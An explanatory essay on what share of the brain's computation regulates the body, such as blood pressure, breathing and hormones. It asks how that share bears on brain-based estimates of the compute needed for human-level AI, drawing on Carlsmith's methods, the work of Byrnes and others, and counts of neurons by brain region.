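# How Much of the Brain's Computation Regulates the Body, and What That Means for Estimates of Human-Level AI

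## What does it mean for brain computation to serve the body?

Brain-based compute estimates are attempts to work out from neuroscience how much computing power a machine would need to do what people can do. The usual unit is the FLOP/s, one floating point operation (a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division) per second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. Forecasters use such figures to estimate when human-level AI might arrive.

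Brains also regulate the body. They adjust the heartbeat, hold temperature steady and set the pace of breathing. A computer program has no body to regulate, so it might need fewer operations per second than a brain. Whether it does depends on what share of the brain's operations regulate the body, and on whether an engineer could leave them out without harming the rest. Carlsmith estimates how much computation is enough, which may be well above the minimum required. Lowering those estimates to account for the missing body therefore means claiming that a smaller amount would also be enough.

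### Neurons and the parts of the brain

The brain's basic working cell is the neuron. *Know Your Brain* (2025), a primer from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), describes its three parts: a cell body, which makes most of the molecules the neuron needs to survive; branching dendrites, which receive signals from other cells; and an axon, which carries signals to another neuron, a muscle or another organ. The axon carries these signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes. At the synapse, the junction with the next cell, a spike triggers the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire its own spike.

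Five regions matter most for what follows. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, a few millimetres thick, best known for perception, language, planning and reasoning. The cerebellum, at the back and underneath, coordinates movement, including learned movements such as playing the piano. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord, and its lowest part, the medulla, controls breathing and heart rate. The hypothalamus, about the size of a pearl, governs hunger, thirst and temperature. The patient-information publisher StayWell notes that it also governs the pituitary gland, which controls the secretion of many hormones. The insula is a patch of cortex hidden in a fold at the side of the brain, and neuroscientists associate it mainly with sensing the inside of the body.

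The brain does not divide neatly into lower parts that look after the body and a cortex that thinks. The insula is part of the cortex but helps regulate the body, and the hypothalamus, one of the lower parts, also wakes us from sleep and affects mood.

### Four meanings of "serving the body"

Someone who says that the brain serves the body may be thinking of the energy that brain cells use to stay alive and intact. All living cells, including those in the liver, need energy for this upkeep, and it is not computation about the body.

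Bodily regulation is the control of the body's internal state, such as heart rate, breathing, temperature, digestion and hormones. Control of movement is a separate job because it concerns the limbs, the eyes and the muscles of speech, and a robot needs some version of it despite having no digestion or hormones to control. Motivation is harder to classify. A thirsty person goes to find water, which takes eyesight, memory and perhaps speech. Counting all of that as regulation would put most of the brain in the category, but leaving it out entirely would ignore how the body gets its water.

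The question is whether to discount the computation that regulates the body. Cell upkeep also matters when the measure is energy, because the brain's energy use includes it. Control of movement matters for the cerebellum and for comparisons between large and small animals. Motivation matters wherever signals about hunger or thirst reach circuits also used for planning and choice.

Physiologists have two rival terms for how regulation works. The older is homeostasis, which means keeping internal variables such as temperature or blood glucose within a workable range. Walter Cannon defined it in 1929, and Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, trace the idea's later history. Textbooks attached it to negative feedback, in which a sensor detects a deviation and a response pushes the variable back. Cannon never required a fixed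 target, and he chose "homeo-" (similar) over "homo-" (the same) to leave room for variation.

Allostasis is regulation by prediction, in which the brain prepares for the body's needs before they arise. Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term in 1988. *Beyond canonical homeostasis* (Burggren and Wang, 2026) reproduces their original definition, which stresses "the subordination of local feedbacks to control by the brain". Sterling went further in *Allostasis* (2012), arguing that correcting errors after the fact is inherently inefficient and could not be the body's main method. Critics reply that the newer term adds nothing, and one of them, the physiologist R. H. S. Carpenter, considered allostasis a vague cluster of ideas that had always belonged to homeostasis.

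The same data can fit either account. Blood glucose dips shortly before a meal. On the feedback account, the dip is a shortage that makes the animal eat. Ramsay and Woods point out that it could equally be preparation for the meal, since animals that expect food release insulin early, which blunts the surge of glucose that follows. Both camps now accept that much regulation is anticipatory, whatever they call it. The difference between feedback and anticipation matters a great deal for an estimate of computation, because a feedback loop can be very simple, while a prediction may draw on anything the animal has learned.

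Either kind of regulation needs information about the body. Interoception is how the nervous system senses and models the body's internal state. According to *Immunoception*, the physiologist Charles Sherrington introduced the adjective "interoceptive" in 1906 for the senses that monitor the body's interior, and later writers widened the term to cover what the brain does with their signals. Much of interoception never reaches awareness. *Interoception as a Mechanism Linking Anxiety, Cardiovascular Disease, and their Co-Occurrence* gives the acidity of the blood as an example. According to *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control* (Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues, 2022), signals from the organs are noisy and ambiguous, so the brain has to infer the body's state from them before it can control anything.

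### An example: standing up

People stand up about 60 times a day, according to *Haemodynamic Parameters Underlying the Relationship between Sarcopenia and Blood Pressure Recovery*. Each time, gravity pulls blood downward. *Orthostatic Intolerance in Older Persons* reports that in a healthy person about 700 ml, or 10 to 15 per cent of the total, can pool in the legs, half of it within the first 20 to 30 seconds. Less blood returns to the heart, so each beat pumps out less and blood pressure falls, typically reaching its lowest point after about ten seconds. *Initial orthostatic hypotension in teenagers and young adults* describes six patients whose pressure drops unusually far. Their systolic pressure (the peak within each beat) fell by a median of 52 mmHg and returned to normal within 20 seconds, but five of the six felt light-headed before it recovered.

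*Neural Control of Tissue Perfusion* (Colombari, Pedrino and colleagues, 2026) describes the circuit that corrects blood pressure. It begins with baroreceptors, stretch-sensitive nerve endings in the walls of the aortic arch and of arteries in the neck. They fire faster when pressure stretches the artery wall and slower when pressure drops. Two nerves carry this signal to the nucleus of the solitary tract, a cluster of neurons in the medulla. From there, one pathway excites the vagus nerve neurons that slow the heart. When pressure falls, this excitation weakens and the heart speeds up.

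Another pathway, with an extra step, controls the blood vessels. The nucleus of the solitary tract excites neurons in the lower medulla that inhibit another group slightly higher up. This higher group fires all the time and, through the spinal cord, drives the sympathetic nerves, which narrow the vessels and strengthen the heartbeat. When blood pressure falls, the inhibition weakens, so the higher group fires more and the vessels narrow. Pressure rises again, the baroreceptors fire faster, and the correction fades.

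The arithmetic in this reflex is slight. Sennesh and colleagues write the response of the baroreceptors as an S-shaped curve:

y = B + R / (1 + e^(−k(x − μ)))

Here x is the blood pressure and y is the activity of the reflex. B is the lowest level of that activity, R is the range over which it can vary, k sets the steepness of the curve, and μ is the pressure at which the reflex responds most strongly. A computer could evaluate this once per heartbeat with very little computation. Choosing μ is harder. When someone runs, pressure has to rise to supply the muscles, and a reflex with a fixed μ would counteract the rise by slowing the heart. The brain instead shifts the whole curve to match the coming demand. *The Arterial Baroreflex Resets with Orthostasis* reports that the curve also shifts when a person stands up.

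Prediction helps because the reflex is slow, running through several synapses and poorly insulated fibres, and can only react to a change that has already happened. *Glutamate and GABA in Vestibulo-Sympathetic Pathway Neurons* describes a faster route, from the balance organs of the inner ear to the same neurons in the medulla, which adjusts pressure as the head moves. Higher parts of the brain control how strongly that route acts. In cats whose upper brain had been disconnected, about half of the medulla's pressure-raising neurons responded to tilts of 10 to 15 degrees. In conscious cats, fewer than 1 per cent did, according to *Descending Influences on Vestibulospinal and Vestibulosympathetic Reflexes*, presumably because such a small tilt does not make blood pool and needs no response.

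An intention to move also changes the reflex that slows the heart when blood pressure rises. *Central command suppresses pressor‐evoked bradycardia at the onset of voluntary standing up* (Ishii, Idesako and colleagues, 2022) compared cats that reared up on their hind legs by themselves, often for food or a toy, with the same cats when an experimenter lifted their forelimbs. As the movement began, the researchers raised the cat's blood pressure by inflating a cuff around the abdominal aorta for about three seconds, and measured how much the heart slowed. It slowed much less when the cat chose to stand, but as much as at rest when the cat was lifted. Without the cuff, average blood pressure rose more when the cat stood voluntarily than when it was lifted. The researchers attribute this to central command, a signal that descends from higher brain centres along with the decision to move and prepares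 the circulation in advance. They had only four cats, and heart rate without the cuff rose similarly in both conditions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Colombari and colleagues list the prefrontal cortex, the insula, the motor cortex and the amygdala, a region central to fear, among the higher brain regions that adjust the reflex. Behaviour also helps control blood pressure. A person who feels faint sits down, and gets up more slowly next time. Over hours and days, the kidneys and hormones take over much of the control, and drinking replaces lost fluid. Finding a drink requires remembering where to get one, so a loop that began with a few relays in the medulla also comes to include memory.

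### Dedicated, involved and removable shares

The part of the brain that regulates blood pressure is much smaller if one counts only the relays in the medulla than if one counts everything that influences them. The same is true of bodily regulation as a whole, so it helps to separate three quantities. The dedicated share is the fraction of the brain whose only known job is bodily regulation. The involved share is the fraction that carries any signal about the body's internal state, whatever else it does. The removable share is the fraction of the brain's computation that could be left out without loss on cognitive tasks, and it is the right one to use when discounting brain-based estimates of the computation needed for human-level AI.

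Suppose a brain has 1,000 neurons that each do the same amount of computing. Regulation is the only known function of 20 of them, so the dedicated share is 2 per cent. Another 380 carry some signal about the heart, the gut or temperature and also do something else. The involved share counts both groups, so it is 40 per cent.

Now suppose an engineer copies this brain into software, with no body attached, and deletes whatever she can without lowering its scores on a set of cognitive tasks. She can delete only 15 of the 20 dedicated neurons, because the other five keep the rest of the brain alert. She has to keep all 380 mixed neurons, but a tenth of what each one computes was useful only to the body. Removing that tenth saves the work of 38 neurons. The removable share is (15 + 38) / 1,000, or 5.3 per cent, and a budget of 1,000 units falls to 947.

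Different assumptions would change that result substantially. If all 20 dedicated neurons helped to keep the brain alert, and the mixed neurons' bodily work could not be separated from their other work, the engineer could remove nothing. The removable share would then be smaller than the dedicated share. A neuron whose only known job is to regulate the body may also have a second job that nobody has looked for.

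The involved share is not a firm upper limit on the removable share either. Some of the 600 neurons that carry no bodily signal might only steer the limbs, or duplicate each other's work. If 450 of them could be removed, the removable share would exceed 40 per cent even if the engineer kept every neuron involved with the heart or the gut. Removing them might save computation, but the saving would not come from omitting bodily regulation.

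We therefore can't infer much about a discount from a large involved share alone. Katsumi, Theriault and colleagues (2022), in *Allostasis as a core feature of hierarchical gradients in the human brain*, propose that allostasis is a whole-brain phenomenon, which would make the involved share very large. Whether the removable share would also be large depends on how far the two kinds of work can be separated. The removable share is also the hardest of the three to observe. Damage to the medulla can stop a person's breathing, and thought then stops for lack of oxygen, but a machine does not need oxygen. To estimate the removable share, we have to assume that something else keeps the hardware running.

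Any of these shares can be measured in neurons, synapses, spikes, energy or mass, and these measures give different results. Suppose the 20 dedicated neurons in the invented brain fire ten times a second, as cells that must hold blood vessels under constant tension might, and the other 980 fire once a second. The dedicated neurons are 2 per cent of all neurons but produce 17 per cent of spikes. If each dedicated neuron sends its signals through 1,000 synapses and each of the others through 5,000, the dedicated neurons have 0.4 per cent of synapses. Multiplying spikes by synapses, which counts the signals that pass between cells, gives a share of about 4 per cent.

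A brain region's energy use includes cell upkeep as well as computation, and its mass includes insulation, blood vessels and support cells. A region's share of the brain can therefore vary widely depending on the measure. For example, the cerebellum holds most of the human brain's neurons but makes up a small part of its mass.

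## How do brain-based compute estimates treat bodily regulation?

Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computation would match the brain. He counted the signals that pass between neurons, scaled up from parts of the brain that machines can partly imitate, calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, and compared the brain's internal communication with a computer's. He deducted nothing for bodily regulation in any of them. A deduction could be made in each, but it would be a fraction of synaptic signals in one method and a fraction of the brain's mass or power in another.

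### Counting spikes through synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do:

total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

Standard signalling includes the effect of each spike on the cell that receives it. That part costs:

number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOPs per spike

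Carlsmith assumes the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second. In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. He allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike to cover how its effect rises and fades over time, plus anything he may have missed. The low end is 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high end is 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

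Standard signalling also includes the process that determines whether each neuron fires. To estimate this, he multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by the compute needed to model one neuron. A unit like those in artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, takes about 100 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about a million. The total again runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks learning fits within the same range and that other kinds of signalling add little. He considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ below 10 per cent.

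Leaving out bodily regulation would multiply the total by (1 − q), where q is the removable share. For the synapse calculation, q is a fraction of all spikes arriving at synapses, weighted by the compute needed to model each one. For firing decisions, q is closer to a fraction of neurons, because the model updates every neuron at fixed intervals whether or not it fires.

Carlsmith relies heavily on a 2003 calculation by Lennie, who worked out from the energy supply that neurons in the cortex can average only about 0.16 spikes per second. Applying this average to regulatory neurons that fire all the time, like the cells in the medulla that keep blood vessels narrowed, would underestimate their firing rate.

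Hormones and other slow chemical signals matter a great deal to the body, but Carlsmith puts them under "other signalling", for which he adds almost no extra compute. He reasons that they travel by diffusion, often act on whole groups of cells, and are infrequent. For example, a nerve ending that releases hormones into the blood may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet, and his estimate already counts those spikes. Removing the hormonal part of regulation would therefore lower the estimate only slightly.

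A circuit in the stomach of crabs and their relatives gives some idea of how much compute it takes to model regulatory neurons. About 30 neurons there produce the rhythms that drive the stomach's muscles, and Carlsmith reports that Hodgkin–Huxley models reproduce those rhythms well. At a million FLOP/s per neuron, modelling the whole circuit would take 3 × 10⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith suspects that a programmer could generate the rhythm directly, without modelling neurons. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told him that most models fail to capture its smooth transitions from one mode to another. If human regulatory circuits are equally simple, they require less compute than their number of neurons suggests, and excluding them lowers a brain-based estimate by less too. But a stomach rhythm is an easy case, and provides little evidence about how much compute it takes to predict what the body will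 need.

### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work a machine can roughly do:

whole-brain FLOP/s = FLOP/s for the part × (size of the brain ÷ size of the part)

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate of this kind in 1988, and Carlsmith sets out his reasoning. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, sends its output to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre signals edges or movement in one patch of the scene. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations, and people can distinguish about ten images per second. That gave 10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina. He put the brain's mass at about 75,000 times the retina's, rounded that to 100,000, and multiplied to get 10¹⁴ calculations per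 second for the whole brain.

Mass is only one way to compare the two. Carlsmith tried several, starting each time from Moravec's 10⁹:

| Basis for comparing brain and retina | Scaling factor | Calculations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² |

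Moravec scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain, including the hypothalamus and the medulla. He therefore implicitly assumed that a gram of hypothalamus does as much useful computing as a gram of retina. To leave out regulation, one would subtract the size of the regulatory tissue from the size of the brain before dividing by the size of the retina, using the same measure for all three.

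The starting figure is a bigger problem. The retina does more than detect edges and movement. For instance, it anticipates where a moving object will be and adapts to changes in light. Carlsmith looked at two neural networks trained to predict the output of retinal cells, which implied 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. He treats this as weak evidence, partly because the networks may be much larger than the task requires.

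Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex, which processes what we see. A program that sorts images into categories about as accurately as people do needs 10⁹ FLOPs per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images per second. His middle case assumes that fully matching human performance takes 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that the task uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's. Dividing 10¹² by those fractions gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He describes the inputs as "very made-up".

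The 1 per cent figure is the weak point of the estimate, because regions of the cortex have more than one function. In mice, the animal's own movements predict activity in the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex. In a study of 307 neurons in the same area in monkeys, the image on display explained more than 15 per cent of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons. Subtracting a "regulatory" region from an estimate of the brain's computation raises a similar problem, because that region may also do things other than regulate the body.

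### Energy and communication

Carlsmith's limit method uses Landauer's principle, a result from physics. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

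This would be a firm ceiling on FLOP/s if the brain, like a digital computer, erased bits with every FLOP. It may not, and Carlsmith admits that the step from bits to FLOP/s needs further argument. Several physicists and computer scientists told him that the brain wastes far too much energy to approach the limit, and he mostly defers to them.

In this method, the share for bodily regulation is a fraction of the brain's power use in watts. Carlsmith considers a similar deduction for energy that isn't used for signalling, most of which goes to cell upkeep. By loose estimates, this is 40 per cent of the brain's energy. Subtracting it would lower the ceiling from 7 × 10²¹ to about 4 × 10²¹, but he keeps the full 20 watts because the change is much less than a factor of ten. A deduction for bodily regulation would have to exceed 40 per cent to lower the ceiling further than this one would.

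The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts counted each spike through a synapse as one step along a link in a network, and estimated that the brain performs roughly 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps per second. Eight leading supercomputers could perform about 500 to 600 FLOPs for every step. If the same ratio held for brains, the brain would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain sends about 10⁹ bytes per second over long distances, much less than a graphics chip of the time. This suggests that the brain's computing power might also be no greater than the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

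Neither the AI Impacts estimate nor Christiano's subtracts anything for bodily regulation. The share used for regulation would again be a fraction of spikes through synapses in the AI Impacts estimate, and a fraction of bytes in Christiano's. Carlsmith did not check either estimate closely.

### Which tasks have to be covered

How much to deduct for bodily regulation depends on what the computer has to do. Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. His examples include writing code to solve a complex problem within an hour and reviewing a scientific paper within a week. He doesn't define "cognitive", but in a note he excludes tasks that are "intuitively particular to the brain's biological substrate". Keeping a heart beating at the right pace seems to be such a task. He also writes that a model need only include the cells involved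 in performing tasks.

He still multiplies numbers for the whole brain, including every synapse in the medulla and the hypothalamus, whether or not it contributes to tasks such as writing code. Counting extra cells does no harm, because he is estimating an amount of compute that is enough. However, his calculation includes cells that his definition would let him subtract.

Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, came closest to making the distinction explicit. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, he distinguished the FLOP/s needed to capture everything the brain does, "including e.g. biological homeostasis", from those needed to capture what is computationally relevant. Homeostasis here could mean regulation of the body or a cell's regulation of its own chemistry, and he gave no figure for either.

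Marblestone's best guess was 10 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, which comes to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s using Carlsmith's count of spikes. The guess is about how much detail to include at each synapse. He thought thousands of FLOPs per spike would be very strange, because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms, all of them noisy. The guess doesn't cover which synapses to include, which is the question that matters for bodily regulation. He did suggest that a trained brain might need fewer neurons than a learning one, since some neurons may be there only to help the brain find a solution.

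Carlsmith briefly discusses leaving whole regions out of the estimate, mostly the cerebellum. The cerebellum holds about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, yet there are reports of people born without one whose intelligence was only mildly affected, if at all. Other researchers dispute some of those reports. Carlsmith doubts these cases justify cutting the compute estimate by 80 per cent, because the cerebellum has about a tenth of the brain's mass, uses less than a tenth of its energy, and may have a similarly modest share of its synapses. He also expects some tasks, perhaps neurosurgery or calligraphy, to depend on it.

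He then makes two general arguments against leaving out parts of the brain. The first is that evolution would be unlikely to keep large, energy-hungry parts that were unnecessary. This argument is weak for bodily regulation, because evolution would keep tissue that keeps an animal alive even if it contributed nothing to reasoning. The second is that leaving parts out is unlikely to reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten. This applies equally to regulation, unless the removable share is above 90 per cent.

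### Estimates that leave something out

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave a wider range than Carlsmith's. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ synapses each and 10 spikes per second to get 10¹⁵ multiplications per second. If each neuron is as complicated as a small neural network, the figure rises to 10²⁰. Both figures cover the whole brain, with no adjustment for bodily regulation.

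He also said that the brain gives roughly half of its hardware to vision. Since computers could already do much of what vision requires with modest resources, he suggested that perhaps the other half was not especially hard either. The figure makes more sense as a share of the cortex, and it can't be a share of neurons because so many of them are in the cerebellum. Regulation need not be confined to the other half. Kording himself told Open Philanthropy that signals important to an animal turn up all over the brain, including signals about movement in the visual cortex. If the same tissue serves several functions, their shares can add up to more than 100 per cent.

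Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, does allow for irrelevant processing in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and lowers several inputs. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, partly because the higher figure seems to be based on every neuron having as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. With at most one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, he gets 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which he regards as a very conservative upper bound.

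He thinks the true requirement is lower partly because human brains spend computation on things an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not need. His example is the sense of smell, and he guesses that the saving is "probably a factor of 2 or something". He doesn't mention bodily regulation or give a calculation for the factor of two. He also leaves the saving out of his headline figure of 10¹⁴, which is one reason that figure is conservative.

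Byrnes can leave out smell because his target is narrower than Carlsmith's. He wants a machine that can invent science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did, which doesn't require identifying smells. Carlsmith wants enough computation for any cognitive task a person can do, and identifying a smell might well count. Bodily regulation is easier to exclude under either definition, as long as the circuits that perform it do nothing else.

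*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also proposes other, much larger reductions. Byrnes suggests a factor of perhaps 100, admittedly without justification, for the difference between understanding what neurons compute and simulating the neurons themselves. An example he added in 2025 shows how large such a difference could be. A programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful imitation of a 1990 games console run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, although the console itself ran at about 3 megahertz. Looser imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Similarly, Carlsmith notes that budgeting one FLOP for every transistor at every clock tick would overestimate a graphics chip's capacity about 200,000 times. A factor of two for the body or the sense of smell is small compared with errors of that size.

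### What the estimates are used for

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used figures like these to predict when computers would have as much computing power as a brain. By 2020, hardware had largely reached those figures. Carlsmith notes that a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku 4 × 10¹⁷, which is above the top of his main range. Researchers still had to create software that could use the hardware well.

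Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used the figures in her work on "biological anchors" to estimate when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI system. Carlsmith wrote his report partly to supply one of her inputs. The figures are whole-brain estimates, with no deduction for regulation. Training a system means running it many times, so reducing the computation needed to run it would also reduce the computation needed to train it, at least if the number of runs stayed the same.

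Brain-based estimates also bear on what hardware human-level AI could eventually run on. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that, after a few years of improvements to the algorithms, one high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with a graphics card that performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, would be enough to run human-level AI. Governments might be able to monitor AI that needed thousands of specialised chips, but they could hardly keep track of gaming PCs. His estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of about 1,000 to change that conclusion, far more than the factor of two he allows for irrelevant processing.

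## How many neurons are in the regions that regulate the body?

As far as anyone can establish, nobody had directly counted the neurons in a whole human brain until 2009. Textbooks gave the total as 100 billion, usually without a reference. In 2007 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent asked senior colleagues about this number. Herculano-Houzel (2009) recalls in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that most thought it was settled, but none could name an original source.

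The later count puts a fairly tight limit on how many neurons could be devoted solely to regulating the body, although it leaves out one of the most important regions.

### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

Neurons are packed more densely in some parts of the brain than in others, so a count based on a few thin slices can be badly wrong. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, avoided this problem by turning the brain into a uniform liquid. They took the preserved brains of four men who had died aged 50 to 71 without cognitive impairment, divided each into three parts and ground the parts up in detergent, which breaks cells apart but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei gives the number of cells.

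Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid, so a small sample can stand for the whole. A dye that binds to DNA makes every nucleus visible under a microscope. An antibody then marks NeuN, a protein that most neurons carry in their nuclei and other brain cells lack. The number of neurons is:

nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of liquid × fraction of nuclei with NeuN

The researchers estimated the fraction by checking at least 500 nuclei per sample, and one brain took them four to six weeks. They found an average of 86 billion neurons and about as many other cells, distributed as follows:

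| Part of the brain | Neurons (billions) | Share of neurons | Mass (grams) | Share of mass | Other cells per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with the white matter beneath it | 16.3 | 19% | 1,233 | 82% | 3.76 |
| Cerebellum | 69.0 | 80% | 154 | 10% | 0.23 |
| Rest of the brain | 0.69 | 0.8% | 118 | 8% | 11.35 |

Most of the neurons are in the cerebellum because its neurons are mostly very small. The hypothalamus and the brainstem, which do most of the routine regulation of the body, are counted in the last row.

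### What the rest of the brain contains

The 0.8 per cent includes neurons in the hypothalamus and the upper two parts of the brainstem (the midbrain and pons), but also those in the basal ganglia, which help to select actions and form habits, and the thalamus, which passes signals from the senses to the cortex. Much of the pons relays signals from the cortex to the cerebellum. Most of the neurons in the 0.8 per cent therefore do something other than regulate the body.

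On the other hand, the count omits some neurons that certainly regulate the body. Azevedo and colleagues excluded the medulla because the cut between brain and spinal cord had fallen at a different level in each autopsy. The best-known count of the human brain's neurons therefore leaves out those that generate the breathing rhythm and those that correct blood pressure when a person stands up. (The paper still lists the inferior olive, which is part of the medulla, as belonging to the rest of the brain, and doesn't explain the inconsistency.) The method also counts several kinds of neuron, including some in the brainstem, as "other cells" because NeuN doesn't mark them.

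Neither omission is likely to change the share much. Herculano-Houzel cites an older compilation that put the whole brainstem, including the medulla, at fewer than a billion neurons. Adding a full billion to the 0.69 billion would count the midbrain and pons twice, yet everything outside the cortex and cerebellum would still have less than 2 per cent of the brain's neurons. Even if all 8.4 billion cells in the last row were neurons and NeuN had missed most of them, the share would be 9 per cent. Azevedo and colleagues consider that improbable, since the region is full of long fibre tracts and the cells that support them.

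An older estimate in BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological quantities, puts 5 to 8 billion neurons in the forebrain outside the neocortex, mainly in the hippocampal region, the basal ganglia and the thalamus. This is harder to reconcile with the table, because it is about ten times the figure for the entire last row. Part of the gap may come from the hippocampus, which is central to memory and which Azevedo and colleagues don't list in the rest of the brain. But none of these structures mainly regulates the body, so the share of neurons dedicated to regulation hardly depends on which estimate is right.

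### Individual centres, the spinal cord and the gut

Counts for single deep centres are much smaller. *Early neurone loss in Alzheimer's disease* reports counts from 19 people without the disease, who had died at an average age of 81. They had about 17,500 neurons in the locus coeruleus, a brainstem cluster that helps keep the brain alert, and about 169,000 in the nucleus basalis, which sends the chemical acetylcholine to the cortex. A single layer of the entorhinal cortex, a small area next to the hippocampus, had about 678,000. Neither of the two deep centres is dedicated to regulating the body, but they show that a centre with few cells can affect most of the brain. The locus coeruleus has roughly one in every five million of the brain's neurons.

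Neurons in the locus coeruleus are also unusually easy to count because they are pigmented. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that most cell populations in the hypothalamus and brainstem are rare and have no visible marker. If a population has only a few thousand neurons, a disease could destroy 30 per cent of them and the loss would fall within the usual counting error.

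The hypothalamus weighs about 4 grams, and the brain outside the cerebral cortex and cerebellum averages about 6 million neurons per gram. At that density, the hypothalamus would have roughly 23 million neurons, or 0.03 per cent of the brain's total, though its true density could easily differ by a factor of two or three. The nucleus of the solitary tract and the breathing rhythm generator are even smaller.

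Some regulation happens outside the brain. Neurons in the spinal cord drive the sympathetic nerves, and the gut has its own network, which can coordinate much of digestion without the brain. Common estimates put each of these systems in the low hundreds of millions of neurons, not far below the figure for the rest of the brain. *How big is the little brain in the gut?* describes existing counts of gut neurons as more anecdotal than actual, and its own human figure relies on gut measurements taken from the literature. Neither system belongs in the dedicated share, because Carlsmith and others estimate the computation of the brain alone. If anything, these neurons make that share smaller, since the gut does work that the brain would otherwise have to do.

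### Is the total known?

The mathematician Alain Goriely thinks that neuroscientists quote the figure of 86 billion with far too much confidence. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, published in the journal *Brain*, reconstructed the four totals behind it from the published average and range: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. He then worked out what such a small sample can support. The 95 per cent confidence interval for an average is

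μ ± t × δ / √n

where μ is the sample's average, δ its standard deviation, n the number of brains and t a factor that grows as samples shrink. For four brains t is 3.18, so the interval is 86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1 / 2, or about 73 to 99 billion.

Lent's group later used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84. The average was 67 billion neurons, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion, which barely overlaps the men's. The women's brains were lighter, and scaling their average up in proportion to weight would raise it to 79 billion. Goriely doubts that weight explains the difference, because the second-lightest of the five brains had the most neurons. Age or unnoticed differences in dissection might contribute. He concludes that we do not know how many neurons the human brain has.

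Lent (2025) replied in the same journal, in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. He defends the method and the figure, and responds to the complaint about sample size by stressing how hard this work is to do on postmortem human brains. He also recommends caution in using the number, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Goriely's statistics seem right to me, but data from nine brains are far better evidence than the earlier, unsourced figure of 100 billion.

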